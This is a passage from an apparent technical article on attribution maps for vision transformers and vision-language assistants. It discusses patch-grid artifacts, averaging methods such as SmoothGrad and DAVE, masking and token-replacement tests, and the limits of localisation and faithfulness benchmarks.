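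Averaging over only two shifts, of zero and two pixels, gives values of 2, 3, 2 and 3, and reduces the largest jump from 3 to 1. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* applies the same kind of averaging to predictions instead of relevance maps. Its method runs an unchanged encoder with the patch grid at several offsets, then realigns the outputs and averages them.

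### Why noise alone leaves the grid

The best-known averaging method doesn't move the image at all. *SmoothGrad* (2017) adds random noise to the pixels, computes a map $M$ for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

$$\hat M(x)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}M(x+\epsilon_k),\qquad \epsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

The noise level $\sigma$ is usually 10% to 20% of the range between the image's lowest and highest pixel values, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). If the speckle differs randomly from copy to copy, averaging 50 copies shrinks it to about a seventh ($1/\sqrt{50}$), while stable relevance keeps its strength. The idea that noisy gradients cause the speckle is a conjecture, as *SmoothGrad* acknowledges. The maps might also look sharper because noise affects some textures more than others.

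The patch embedding explains why the grid survives. If $g_i^{(k)}$ is the gradient at token $i$ in copy $k$, the average pixel gradient in that patch is

$$\frac1n\sum_k E^\top g_i^{(k)}=E^\top\Big(\frac1n\sum_k g_i^{(k)}\Big)$$

Noise changes the token gradients, but the pixel gradients are still a mixture of the same filters, and the pattern still restarts at every patch border. In the four-pixel example, if two noisy copies have token gradients of 0.8 and 1.2, the pixel gradients again average 1, 2, 3 and 4. Averaging may even make the grid easier to see, because it reduces the speckle.

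Several methods, notably SmoothGrad, leave a visible patch grid in the example maps in *DAVE*. Bacha and George leave open whether the speckle reflects real features of the model. If it does, SmoothGrad would remove information along with the noise.

### How DAVE builds a map

*DAVE* combines noise with spatial changes, and corrects the gradient first. It writes each layer as an operation $L(X)$ that depends on the input $X$ and acts on that same input, plus a constant $B$. The derivative then has two parts:

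$$F(X)=L(X)X+B,\qquad D_XF=\underbrace{L(X)}_{\text{effective transformation}}+\underbrace{\big(D_XL(X)(\cdot)\big)X}_{\text{operator variation}}$$

The effective transformation is what the layer did to this input, and the operator variation is how that transformation would change if the input changed slightly. For GELU at $x=1$, the derivative is 1.08, of which 0.84 is the gate's value and 0.24 comes from the change in the gate. DAVE drops the operator variation because it can amplify tiny changes in the input. For a standard vision transformer, this amounts to treating attention weights, gates and denominators as constants, as LibraGrad does.

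Chaining the effective transformations of all layers gives one set of weights for the whole network, $W(X)$, with one weight per input value. These weights still contain the grid. DAVE therefore adds noise $\epsilon$ to the image, applies a random spatial change $\tau$, computes the weights for the altered image and undoes the spatial change on the weights. It averages the results and multiplies them by the original pixels:

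$$\mathrm{DAVE}(X)=\mathbb E_{\tau,\epsilon}\Big[\tau^{-1}\big(W(\tau(X+\epsilon))\big)\Big]\odot X$$

The experiments use 50 samples, each with one forward and one backward pass. More samples brought no further improvement in the test scores.

Each spatial change includes a rotation between −20° and 20° and a shift of up to a tenth of the image in each direction. Half of the copies are also mirrored. The shifts matter most near the centre, where rotation moves pixels least. A 20° rotation moves a pixel 100 pixels from the centre by about 35 pixels, but one 5 pixels from the centre by less than 2. Rotation alone would therefore leave much of the grid in the middle, where photographs usually show their subject. On a 224-pixel image, the largest shift is 22 pixels, which is more than the width of a 16-pixel patch. Pixels shifted off one side reappear on the opposite side, which can create a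 false edge in the altered image.

The noise can be strong. For ordinary models, DAVE mixes image and noise as

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x+\sqrt{1-(1-t)^2}\;\epsilon,\qquad t\in[0,\,0.5]$$

where $\epsilon$ has a standard deviation of 1. At $t=0.5$ the image keeps half its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87. Since normalised pixels have a standard deviation of about 1, the noise then outweighs the image. It is hard to call this a small change.

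*DAVE* assumes that artifacts stay fixed in space while relevance moves with the image, as co-author Siddhartha Gairola explains in a talk on the paper. Even if this holds, averaging removes a fixed pattern only if the shifts are large compared with the pattern. For example, if an artifact makes relevance rise evenly from the left border to the right, equal shifts in both directions leave the slope unchanged. Mirroring would level this slope, but neither mirroring nor small shifts would remove a broad bright area in the centre.

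The finished map also doesn't decompose the logit, because it multiplies weights from 50 altered images by the pixels of the original. Gairola lists the relevance of the network's constants as an unsolved problem. These constants include the position embeddings, so the map also leaves out the position embeddings' share of the logit.

### Localisation in classifiers

The grid pointing game puts four photographs of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid and explains the score of one class. The version that *DAVE* defines in its appendix measures the share of positive relevance that falls on the photograph of that class. An even spread would give 25%. The energy score uses a single photograph and measures the share inside the rectangle around the object. All values in the table are percentages.

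| Method | Grid, ViT-B | Grid, DeiT-B | Grid, DeiT-III-B | Grid, DINO-B | Energy, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 32.7 | 30.3 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 55.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.3 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 56.0 |
| LeGrad | 47.7 | 42.6 | 34.6 | 29.0 | 80.1 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 | 54.6 | 53.8 | 37.5 | 60.8 |
| LRP variant of Chefer and colleagues | 55.0 | 55.5 | 52.3 | 50.0 | 80.8 |
| DAVE | 60.2 | 63.5 | 65.8 | 51.3 | 78.6 |

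SmoothGrad hardly improves on gradient × input and is slightly worse on two of the four models. DAVE has the best grid score on all four, but its lead over the next-best method ranges from 1.4 points on DINO-B to 11.9 on DeiT-III-B. On ViT-B it beats AttnLRP by 1.8 points, but it needs 50 samples. Its energy score is 2.2 points below AttnLRP's on ViT-B and leads by 0.5 to 2.6 points on the other three models.

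Coarse maps can also do well on these tests, so the scores don't show that DAVE's fine detail is right. The LRP variant, with one value per patch, comes close to DAVE or beats it in several columns. In DAVE's deletion test, which removes the least relevant pixels first, the classifier's confidence fell least with DAVE's maps on ViT-B and DeiT-III-B. That is good evidence that DAVE can identify pixels the model doesn't need, but weaker evidence about how well it ranks the pixels that matter most.

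It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from averaging. Unlike SmoothGrad, DAVE corrects the gradient and applies spatial changes, and the paper illustrates the separate steps with example maps rather than scores. Averaging AttnLRP maps over the same 50 altered copies would be a useful comparison.

The B-cos models come closer to isolating the effect of averaging. A B-cos network replaces linear layers with ones that push the weights to align with the input, so that the effective transformation can serve as the model's own explanation. DAVE adds averaging to this explanation, using Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2.

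| B-cos model | Grid: own explanation | Grid: DAVE | Energy: own explanation | Energy: DAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without convolutional stem | 79.7 | 84.0 | 69.4 | 78.6 |
| With convolutional stem | 87.7 | 88.4 | 75.6 | 79.6 |

Averaging helps more without the stem, as expected if it removes a grid that the stem already weakens. On the grid score, the stem alone gains 8.0 points and averaging alone gains 4.3. The two networks were trained separately, so some of the difference between them may have other causes. For an existing encoder, only averaging is possible without retraining.

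None of these models is CLIP. ICML 2026 accepted the paper, but neither the conference abstract nor the slides mention a test on CLIP or an assistant. Gairola's talk lists CLIP, SigLIP and LLaVA as next steps.

### Rescaled copies in assistants

A related method, from *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), does work on assistants, though it doesn't trace relevance back through the encoder. It starts from the logit lens, which multiplies an image token's vector inside the language model by the model's output matrix to get the logit for a given answer word. Doing this for every image token gives a token-level map.

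An object that covers parts of several cells can produce a patchy map that depends on where the cell borders fall. Liang and colleagues therefore average maps from copies of the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size, since the borders fall differently in each. They use the same answer word for every copy, and before averaging they convert each map to the original grid and scale it to run from 0 to 1.

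A second step reduces interference from the words before the answer word. It combines the maps of those words into one, estimates how much of that combined map is present in the answer word's map, and subtracts that amount. The table shows the results for captions of photographs from COCO. "Object overlap" compares the map for a word like "umbrella" with the object's outline. "Function words" measures how much of the map stays dark for words like "the". The last column is the harmonic mean of the two.

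| Model and map | Object overlap | Function words | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B, one size | 24.82 | 43.34 | 31.57 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, three sizes averaged | 25.81 | 63.21 | 36.65 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, averaging and subtraction | 29.35 | 91.57 | 44.45 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, one size | 25.41 | 39.74 | 31.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, three sizes averaged | 27.59 | 48.88 | 35.27 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaging and subtraction | 30.62 | 87.32 | 45.34 |

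Averaging raises the combined score by 5.1 points on Qwen2-VL and 4.3 on LLaVA, but most of this gain comes from the function words. Object overlap rises by only 1.0 and 2.2 points. Averaging seems to help mainly by weakening isolated peaks in maps that should be dark. Counting this as an improvement assumes that function words need no visual evidence, which is doubtful for a preposition like "under".

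Subtraction alone gives higher combined scores (41.78 on Qwen2-VL and 42.19 on LLaVA) than averaging alone. Interference from earlier words therefore appears to be a bigger problem for an assistant's token-level maps than the one averaging addresses.

The full method also did better when Liang and colleagues removed the 10% of pixels each method ranked highest. On Qwen2-VL-2B, this lowered the answer word's log-probability by 1.205, compared with 0.942 for TAM, the best earlier method in their main comparison. They didn't report this test for averaging alone.

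### What averaging can get wrong

An averaged map explains a neighbourhood of images, and the original image may not be typical of them. Suppose a score is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ and a pixel has the value 0.9. The score and its gradient are both zero. With noise of standard deviation 0.2, about 31% of the noisy copies exceed 1, so the average gradient is 0.31 and the pixel receives relevance for a score it didn't contribute to. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the drawback of averaging as slightly less precise local attributions.

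One reply to this objection is that if the gradient changes erratically between two images that nobody can tell apart, the gradient at one of them is a poor explanation too, and the average may be closer to what we want to know. But this only works if the model gives much the same answer for the copies. *DAVE* checked this for three classifiers on 6,000 images and chose ±20° because the median change in probability was small in that range. The median can be small even if the prediction collapsed on some images. It is safer to record the answer's logit for every copy of the image being explained, and to use milder changes if it varies a lot.

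Averaging is especially likely to weaken the relevance of small evidence. Suppose an assistant reads a price, and the answer depends on a decimal point that is visible in only 10 of 50 noisy copies. If the point has no relevance in the other 40, its average relevance is a fifth of its average in those 10, while the large price tag around it may keep almost all of its relevance. Rescaling has a similar effect, because a letter 5 pixels tall shrinks to 2.5 pixels in a half-size copy. Liang and colleagues warn that aggressive resizing can make the evidence in individual copies less stable.

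Averaging can also hide computation that should depend on position. For example, a model might answer "left" by giving a cat a weight of +1 in the left half of the image and −1 in the right half. If the cat is on the left, its relevance should be positive. In a mirrored copy, the cat is on the right and gets a weight of −1, which lands on the original cat when the map is flipped back. With equal numbers of mirrored and unmirrored copies, the cat's relevance averages to zero, even though the cat is the whole reason for the answer.

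Mirroring also reverses written text, and rotation changes answers about angles. The minute hand of a clock moves 6° per minute, so a rotation of 20° changes the reading by more than three minutes. DAVE's check doesn't cover such cases, because an ImageNet classifier mostly names objects, and tilting an object doesn't change its name. For an assistant, which changes are harmless depends on the question. Small shifts work for most questions, including those about left and right, as long as nothing relevant leaves the image.

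Some artifacts also move with the image. High-norm tokens tend to form over plain patches, so one over the sky may follow the sky when the photograph shifts. Its bright square in the relevance map would then land in the same place after every realignment, and averaging would preserve it. If the token jumps between sky patches instead, averaging would make the square fade. DAVE's largest gain was on DeiT-III, which has high-norm tokens, but the paper doesn't examine what happened to them.

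### Cost for an assistant

Using 50 samples is practical for a small classifier. For an assistant, the gradient also has to pass through the language model, and every answer token needs its own map. If we keep the answer text fixed, one forward pass per image copy is enough for all the tokens, but each token still needs its own backward pass for every copy. A ten-token answer then takes 50 forward and 500 backward passes, compared with 1 and 10 for ordinary maps. Explaining only the one or two tokens that contain the answer avoids most of these passes.

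Liang and colleagues' averaging takes far less computation because the logit lens needs no backward pass. Averaging over three image sizes took 1.76 seconds per image on Qwen2-VL-2B, compared with 1.61 seconds for TAM, since the model generates the full answer only for the original image. However, the method does not trace relevance back through the encoder, so its maps show no detail within a patch.

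A compromise for pixel-level maps is to shift the image by 0 or 7 pixels along each axis, which takes only four copies. With LLaVA's 14-pixel patches, this works like the two shifts in the four-pixel example and leaves a weaker grid that repeats every 7 pixels. It won't remove much speckle, but it keeps text legible and the cat on the left side of the image.

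## Testing whether a pattern is evidence or artifact

Averaging can make a bright square fade or leave it in place, but we can't tell from either result whether the model used the part of the image under the square. Suppose someone shows LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of a street and asks what the sign says, and it answers "Stop". In this made-up example, half of the image's relevance for that word lies on the stop sign, a quarter lies on three patches of clear sky, and the remainder is spread thinly over the rest of the street. The relevance on the sky could be an artifact, or the model could have stored something useful in those patches' tokens. The tests below are ordered from least to most work.

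### Norms, other answers and a shifted image

The first step is to plot the norms of the patch tokens at the layer from which the projector takes them. If the norms of the three sky tokens are several times the image's median, they are high-norm tokens. The median is a safer reference than the fixed cutoff of 75 in *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike* (2026), which applies to CLIP's last layer and not to the one LLaVA uses. If the norms are ordinary, the squares could still come from sinks that form inside the language model, which the sink score of Kang and colleagues can detect.

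Norms can also rule out an explanation. Suppose the image has eight high-norm tokens, all in the sky, and only three of them are bright in the relevance map. High norm alone can't be the cause, because the other five would be bright too.

The next test is to compute maps for other answers. A simple choice is to keep the question and explain the logit of "Yield" at the same text position. Suppose the sky patches receive 5 units of relevance for "Stop" and 4.8 for "Yield", while the sign receives 10 for "Stop" and 3 for "Yield". The softmax that converts logits to probabilities depends only on the differences between logits, so the 4.8 units that both answers share do not favour "Stop". The sky accounts for 0.2 units of the difference and the sign for 7.

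Changing the question is a broader test. LLaVA's encoder never receives the question, so an image's tokens are the same for "What does the sign say?" and "What colour is the car?" Only the relevance they receive from the language model can change. If the squares are equally bright for every question, they probably mark a sink, but a token that summarises the whole scene might also help with every question, so equal brightness doesn't rule out real use.

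The next test is to shift the image by half a patch, which is 7 pixels for LLaVA, by cropping the photograph slightly differently. A pattern caused by the patch grid stays in place while the street in the photograph moves. A full-patch shift couldn't reveal this because the grid pattern repeats every 14 pixels, but it is the better test for position embeddings. Away from the border, it moves the same patch contents into the next cell, so squares in the relevance map that stay in their old cells probably depend on position.

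If the squares jump to other parts of the sky while the logit of "Stop" stays the same, the logit evidently doesn't depend on which part they cover. Squares that follow the same part of the sky are harder to interpret, since both real evidence and high-norm tokens can cause this.

Shifting an image can also expose an unstable attribution rule. If the map changes a lot while the model's computation hardly changes, the rule is the likely cause. Nishankar and colleagues prove that HiLRP's map moves exactly with the image if every intermediate token does, but in practice the tokens do so only approximately. When they shifted images by whole attention windows on Swin-T, the forward pass changed by about 0.07, and the rank correlation between HiLRP's maps before and after the shift was about 0.90. For plain gradient maps, the correlation was only 0.41 to 0.61.

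### Following the relevance back to the pixels

Before reading a pixel-level map closely, one should print the total relevance at each layer. In the street scene, suppose the logit is 25 and 20 units of it enter the encoder. With LRP, the total over the tokens should stay near 20 in every block, apart from what goes to constants. If it drops to zero at a LayerNorm, a rule is missing there, and no map from below that layer can be trusted, however good it looks. A shortfall only in the patch embedding is less worrying, because the γ-rule can cause one there.

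Totals don't show where the sky's share went. Because the backward pass is linear when the rules are fixed, one can trace that share separately by starting the pass with the 5 units on the three sky tokens and zero on every other token, then checking which pixels receive relevance. If 4 of the 5 units end up on the stop sign, this suggests the sky tokens had collected information from it. If they end up in the position embeddings, the squares come from the tokens' positions in the grid rather than from image content.

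This helps in comparing the token-level map with the pixel-level one. The squares may disappear from the pixel-level map for either of those reasons, and the separate pass distinguishes between them. If the squares remain, the sky's pixels may have mattered, but the squares may also remain because LRP tends to leave relevance in place when it reaches the few very large entries of a high-norm token.

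All these comparisons rely on the attribution rule, which can be consistent and still wrong. To find out what the answer depends on, we have to change something and run the model again.

### Masking the sky and replacing its tokens

To mask the sky patches, we paint them the colour of the surrounding sky, then run the whole assistant with the answer text fixed and record the logit of "Stop". This might lower the logit from 25 to 24.9. Painting over the sign should lower it much more, for example to 15. Masking three random patches as well would show how much the logit moves when nothing important is removed.

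Next, we run the original photograph through the encoder and replace the three sky tokens just before the projector. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the average visual token over the ImageNet validation images as the replacement, which removes what is specific to the image but stays close to what the language model received in training. A vector of zeros would be a poor substitute because the model never received one. Suppose the logit now falls to 22.

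Both results can be right. When we paint over the sky, the encoder runs again on the new pixels. The patches are still plain, so high-norm tokens can form there again, or elsewhere in the sky, and collect the same information from the sign. Replacing the tokens at the end removes that information, and no later layer can store it again.

| After masking the sky pixels | After replacing the sky tokens | Likely meaning |
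|---|---|---|
| Logit unchanged | Logit unchanged | The answer needs neither, or other tokens hold the same information |
| Logit unchanged | Logit falls | The tokens hold information from elsewhere in the image |
| Logit falls | Logit falls | The sky was evidence, or both changes disturbed the model |
| Logit falls | Logit unchanged | The sky's information had already moved to other tokens, or the mask itself misled the model |

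The bright squares in the second row describe the tokens fairly but are misleading about the pixels. One more run can show where the information came from. Painting over the sign lowers the logit to 15. If putting the three sky tokens from the original run back in then raises it to 17, those tokens carried information about the sign.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) did a similar experiment with vision transformers that count objects. It took an object's middle-layer token from an image with one object and copied it into the same position in an image with two. The prediction changed from 2 to 1, although both objects were still there. The token evidently held information about the number of objects in the whole image as well as about its own patch.

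How we interpret a replacement depends on how many tokens we replace and at which layer. If we replace the sky tokens in an early block, later blocks can recover the information. If the answer stays the same because many tokens hold copies, replacing three of them shows little. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) found that swapping the activation at a single position, a common technique in language models, doesn't work in vision-language models because visual information spreads over many image tokens. Seeing an effect required swapping the whole sequence. Swapping only the text tokens changed at most 2% of the answers in nine models.

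Deleting high-norm tokens can also break attention layers that rely on them. Jiang and colleagues instead move their activations to a test-time register, which removes them from the image patches but keeps a high-norm token available inside the encoder.

### Causal tracing in CLIP and larger models

The run that put the sky tokens back is a small case of causal tracing. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, applied this technique to vision encoders one token at a time. They ran the model on the original image, on a corrupted copy, and on the corrupted copy with one token at one layer restored to its original value. The token's causal contribution is the share of the lost score that comes back:

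$$\Gamma=\frac{r-c}{o-c}$$

Here $o$ is the score for the original image, $c$ the score for the corrupted copy and $r$ the score after restoring the token. For the sky tokens, which we restored as a group, the formula gives (17 − 15)/(25 − 15) = 0.2. Kumar S and colleagues, however, corrupted the whole image with noise. Their score for CLIP was the similarity between the image and a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt".

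They then compared $\Gamma$ with the intersection over union (IoU) of the token's patch and a box around the object. Across 100 samples, the correlation between the two was 0.062, so overlap explains about 0.4% of the variance in causal contribution. The correlation was weak at every layer, though it rose slightly towards the final layers. One token restored 71.8% of the lost score although its IoU was only 0.049, and several other influential tokens didn't touch the box.

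Kumar S and colleagues repeated the analysis on larger models with two kinds of corruption, blur and the noise used in diffusion models. The ± values show the spread across random seeds. The last two columns show the average contribution of the most influential token.

| Model | Correlation, noise | Correlation, blur | Largest contribution, noise | Largest contribution, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
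| DeepSeek-VL | 0.053 ± 0.033 | 0.052 ± 0.004 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.091 ± 0.042 | 0.029 ± 0.010 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.042 ± 0.017 | −0.022 ± 0.005 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.051 ± 0.033 | 0.046 ± 0.000 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| InternVL | 0.040 ± 0.022 | 0.012 ± 0.003 | 0.39 | 0.32 |

In LLaVA-1.5, restoring a single token brought back most of the lost score, so the correlations aren't low for lack of influential tokens. Yet a token's influence had almost no relation to the object's location. If this is right, an accurate token-level map should often show relevance outside the object, and we can't dismiss our three sky squares just because they aren't on the sign.

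However, using IoU to measure overlap makes the result less clear than it looks. A patch entirely inside a box the size of 20 patches has an IoU of 1/20, or 0.05, so the token with an IoU of 0.049 could lie wholly on the lady. If the calculation pools images, patches inside large boxes also count as worse matches than patches inside small ones. The share of each patch that lies inside the box would be a better measure. This problem doesn't affect the influential tokens with no overlap.

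Restoring one token at a time also misses evidence that depends on several tokens together. Suppose 12 tokens cover the stop sign and the model recognises it when any six are intact. Each token then has a measured contribution of zero, although together they determine the answer.

Kumar S and colleagues acknowledge that their study is preliminary. They used ten runs per setting for most of the larger models and six for InternVL. A sixth model, SmolVLM, had only one run, and its results include a negative Jaccard index, which is impossible for a measure of overlap between sets. They plan to test SigLIP encoders and more model generations. They don't report token norms, so we can't tell whether the influential background tokens were high-norm tokens.

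Other studies found a closer link to the object. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* replaced all of an object's tokens at once in three assistants, which reduced performance far more than replacing the same number of random tokens or tokens chosen by their gradients. Performance fell further when the replaced area extended beyond the object's outline and only slightly when it stopped short, so much of the information seems to be near the boundary. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) uses the same kind of replacement on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, also with random tokens as a control. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traced captions back through the model and reported that nouns and adjectives depend on a small set of image regions, with example images as evidence.

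These results can be compatible, because the tokens on an object can be essential as a group while the most influential single token lies elsewhere. It makes sense to replace the three sky tokens and the sign's tokens as separate groups, and to compare each with a random group of the same size.

### Scores that miss the problem

Few people test individual squares this way. Most papers report an average score over many images, and several popular scores would miss the sky squares completely.

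The pointing game checks only whether the brightest pixel is on the object, so it would probably give the map a perfect score even with a quarter of its relevance on the sky. In the HiLRP benchmark of Nishankar and colleagues, the fixed central blob that gets a nearly perfect score on this test also had the highest average precision and IoU. The better measure there was the share of relevance on the object, compared with the share of the image that the object covers. The blob takes almost no computation, so any paper that reports localisation scores could include it as a baseline.

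The pointing game can't detect a broken decomposition either, because a map that sums to zero can still have its brightest pixel on the object.

Stability can also mislead, because a map that hardly depends on the image is bound to be stable. In Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?*, attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of all layers together, produced maps that changed less under small image changes than those of any other method on ViT-B/16. But the maps were almost flat, and their brightest pixel was in the object's box 64% of the time, against 61% for a random pixel.

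Faithfulness correlation is meant to test the model's behaviour instead. It replaces random sets of pixels, records how much the model's score drops for each set, and correlates the drops with the total relevance of the pixels in each set. In HiLRP's benchmark, the average correlations for 118 combinations of model and method ranged only from −0.072 to +0.085, while the correlations for individual images had a standard deviation of about 0.23. The companion benchmark found no consistent difference between methods (p = 0.57). Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the models tolerating masking so well that their scores barely change.

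The settings may contribute just as much to the result. The companion benchmark changed 224 features at a time, which is 0.4% of the image if these are single pixels, and used only 20 sets per image. Correlations between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{19}$, or 0.23, which matches the observed spread. More sets would reduce this noise, but the averages would probably stay near zero unless the sets were also larger. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to this configuration and leave others to future work.

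An alternative test compares maps with Shapley values. The Shapley value of an image segment is its average effect on the score when segments are added in many random orders, so evidence that has copies elsewhere still gets some credit. On EfficientViT-B2, the rank correlation with these values was 0.42 for HiLRP and 0.08 for Grad-CAM. On Swin-T, the two were nearly equal, at 0.53 and 0.52. The comparison used 50 images and three networks, none of which was CLIP.

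A method's score on one network is also a poor predictor of its score on another. Across the eight networks in the companion benchmark, the methods' pointing-game rankings had an average correlation of only 0.35. Good results on ResNet are therefore a weak reason to trust a method on an assistant's encoder.

### Deletion and insertion with assistants

Deletion and insertion apply the masking test to a whole map. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, used them on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-1.5-7B with questions from POPE, which asks whether a certain object is in the image. They divided each image $x$ into 64 regions. For a set of regions $S$, the model receives

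$$x_S=m_S\odot x+(1-m_S)\odot x_0$$

where $m_S$ is 1 inside the chosen regions and 0 elsewhere, and $x_0$ is a baseline image that fills the rest. Insertion starts from the baseline and adds regions in order of relevance, while deletion removes them from the full image in the same order. Both record the probability of the answer token at each step and average it. A good map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

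The gap between the scores is informative because a random order should give the same average for both, since the model receives random sets of every size in each case. The table includes LLaVA-CAM, which makes heatmaps from activations and gradients, and IGOS++, which optimises a mask using gradients. Greedy search repeatedly adds the region that raises the score most. TRACE, Gu and colleagues' method, samples sets of ten regions to give greedy search a better start.

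| Assistant | Method | Insertion | Deletion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | LLaVA-CAM | 0.765 | 0.774 | −0.008 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | IGOS++ | 0.775 | 0.754 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Greedy search | 0.931 | 0.371 | 0.560 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | TRACE and greedy search | 0.935 | 0.367 | 0.568 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-CAM | 0.756 | 0.774 | −0.017 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | IGOS++ | 0.788 | 0.759 | 0.029 |
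| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Greedy search | 0.915 | 0.484 | 0.431 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | TRACE and greedy search | 0.917 | 0.469 | 0.447 |

LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++ rank the regions barely better than chance. An insertion score of 0.77 here mostly reflects how easily the assistants give the same answer with much of the image missing, even though the score seems high on its own.

The search methods have an advantage on insertion scores because they choose regions by the same probability that insertion measures. Their low deletion scores are more convincing, since the search in these experiments didn't optimise deletion. The search takes about 4,000 model runs per image. A region covers about nine of LLaVA's patches on average, so the test is also too coarse to show whether a single bright square, let alone the detail inside it, is correct.

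Gu and colleagues also tried to correct wrong answers on RePOPE, a version of POPE with corrected labels. After TRACE kept ten of the 64 regions, Qwen answered correctly in 255 of 270 cases (94.44%) and LLaVA in 288 of 300 (96.00%). TRACE chose those regions using the probability of the right answer, so the result shows that a helpful mask exists for nearly every image, but it doesn't show what caused the original mistake. When a model had reported an object that isn't there, hiding most of the photograph may produce a "no" simply because little of the image is left. Random masks of the same size would show how often that happens.

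This points to a general weakness of masking. An assistant is trained on few photographs that are mostly blanked out, so a drop in the logit combines the loss of evidence with the effect of a strange input. A grey rectangle over the stop sign may also look like a blank sign. Liang and colleagues therefore keep the answer text fixed and mask or restore only 10%, 20% or 30% of the image, to keep the strangeness of the input from dominating the result. The three sky patches are only 0.5% of LLaVA's input, so a small mask is a more trustworthy test of them than a full deletion curve. It also helps to repeat the test with a second fill, such as a blur, and check that the logit changes by a similar amount.

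Editing the object out of the photograph avoids obvious masks. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) does this and measures the change across all possible answers:

$$\frac12\sum_k|p_k-p'_k|$$

where $p_k$ and $p'_k$ are the probabilities of answer $k$ before and after the edit. This detects a change even when the top answer stays the same, and it ignores a drop that affects all logits equally. The edits are imperfect. A manual check of 141 examples found that the edit and its description were correct in 87.9% of them.

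Even after a flawless edit, an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the removed pixels were irrelevant. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removed an essential part of an object in 118 images, and assistants often reported that the part was still visible. If someone erases the letters from the stop sign, the assistant may still answer "Stop" because the sign is red and octagonal. The letters may have contributed to the original answer, and erasing them may change the logit for "Stop" without changing the word.
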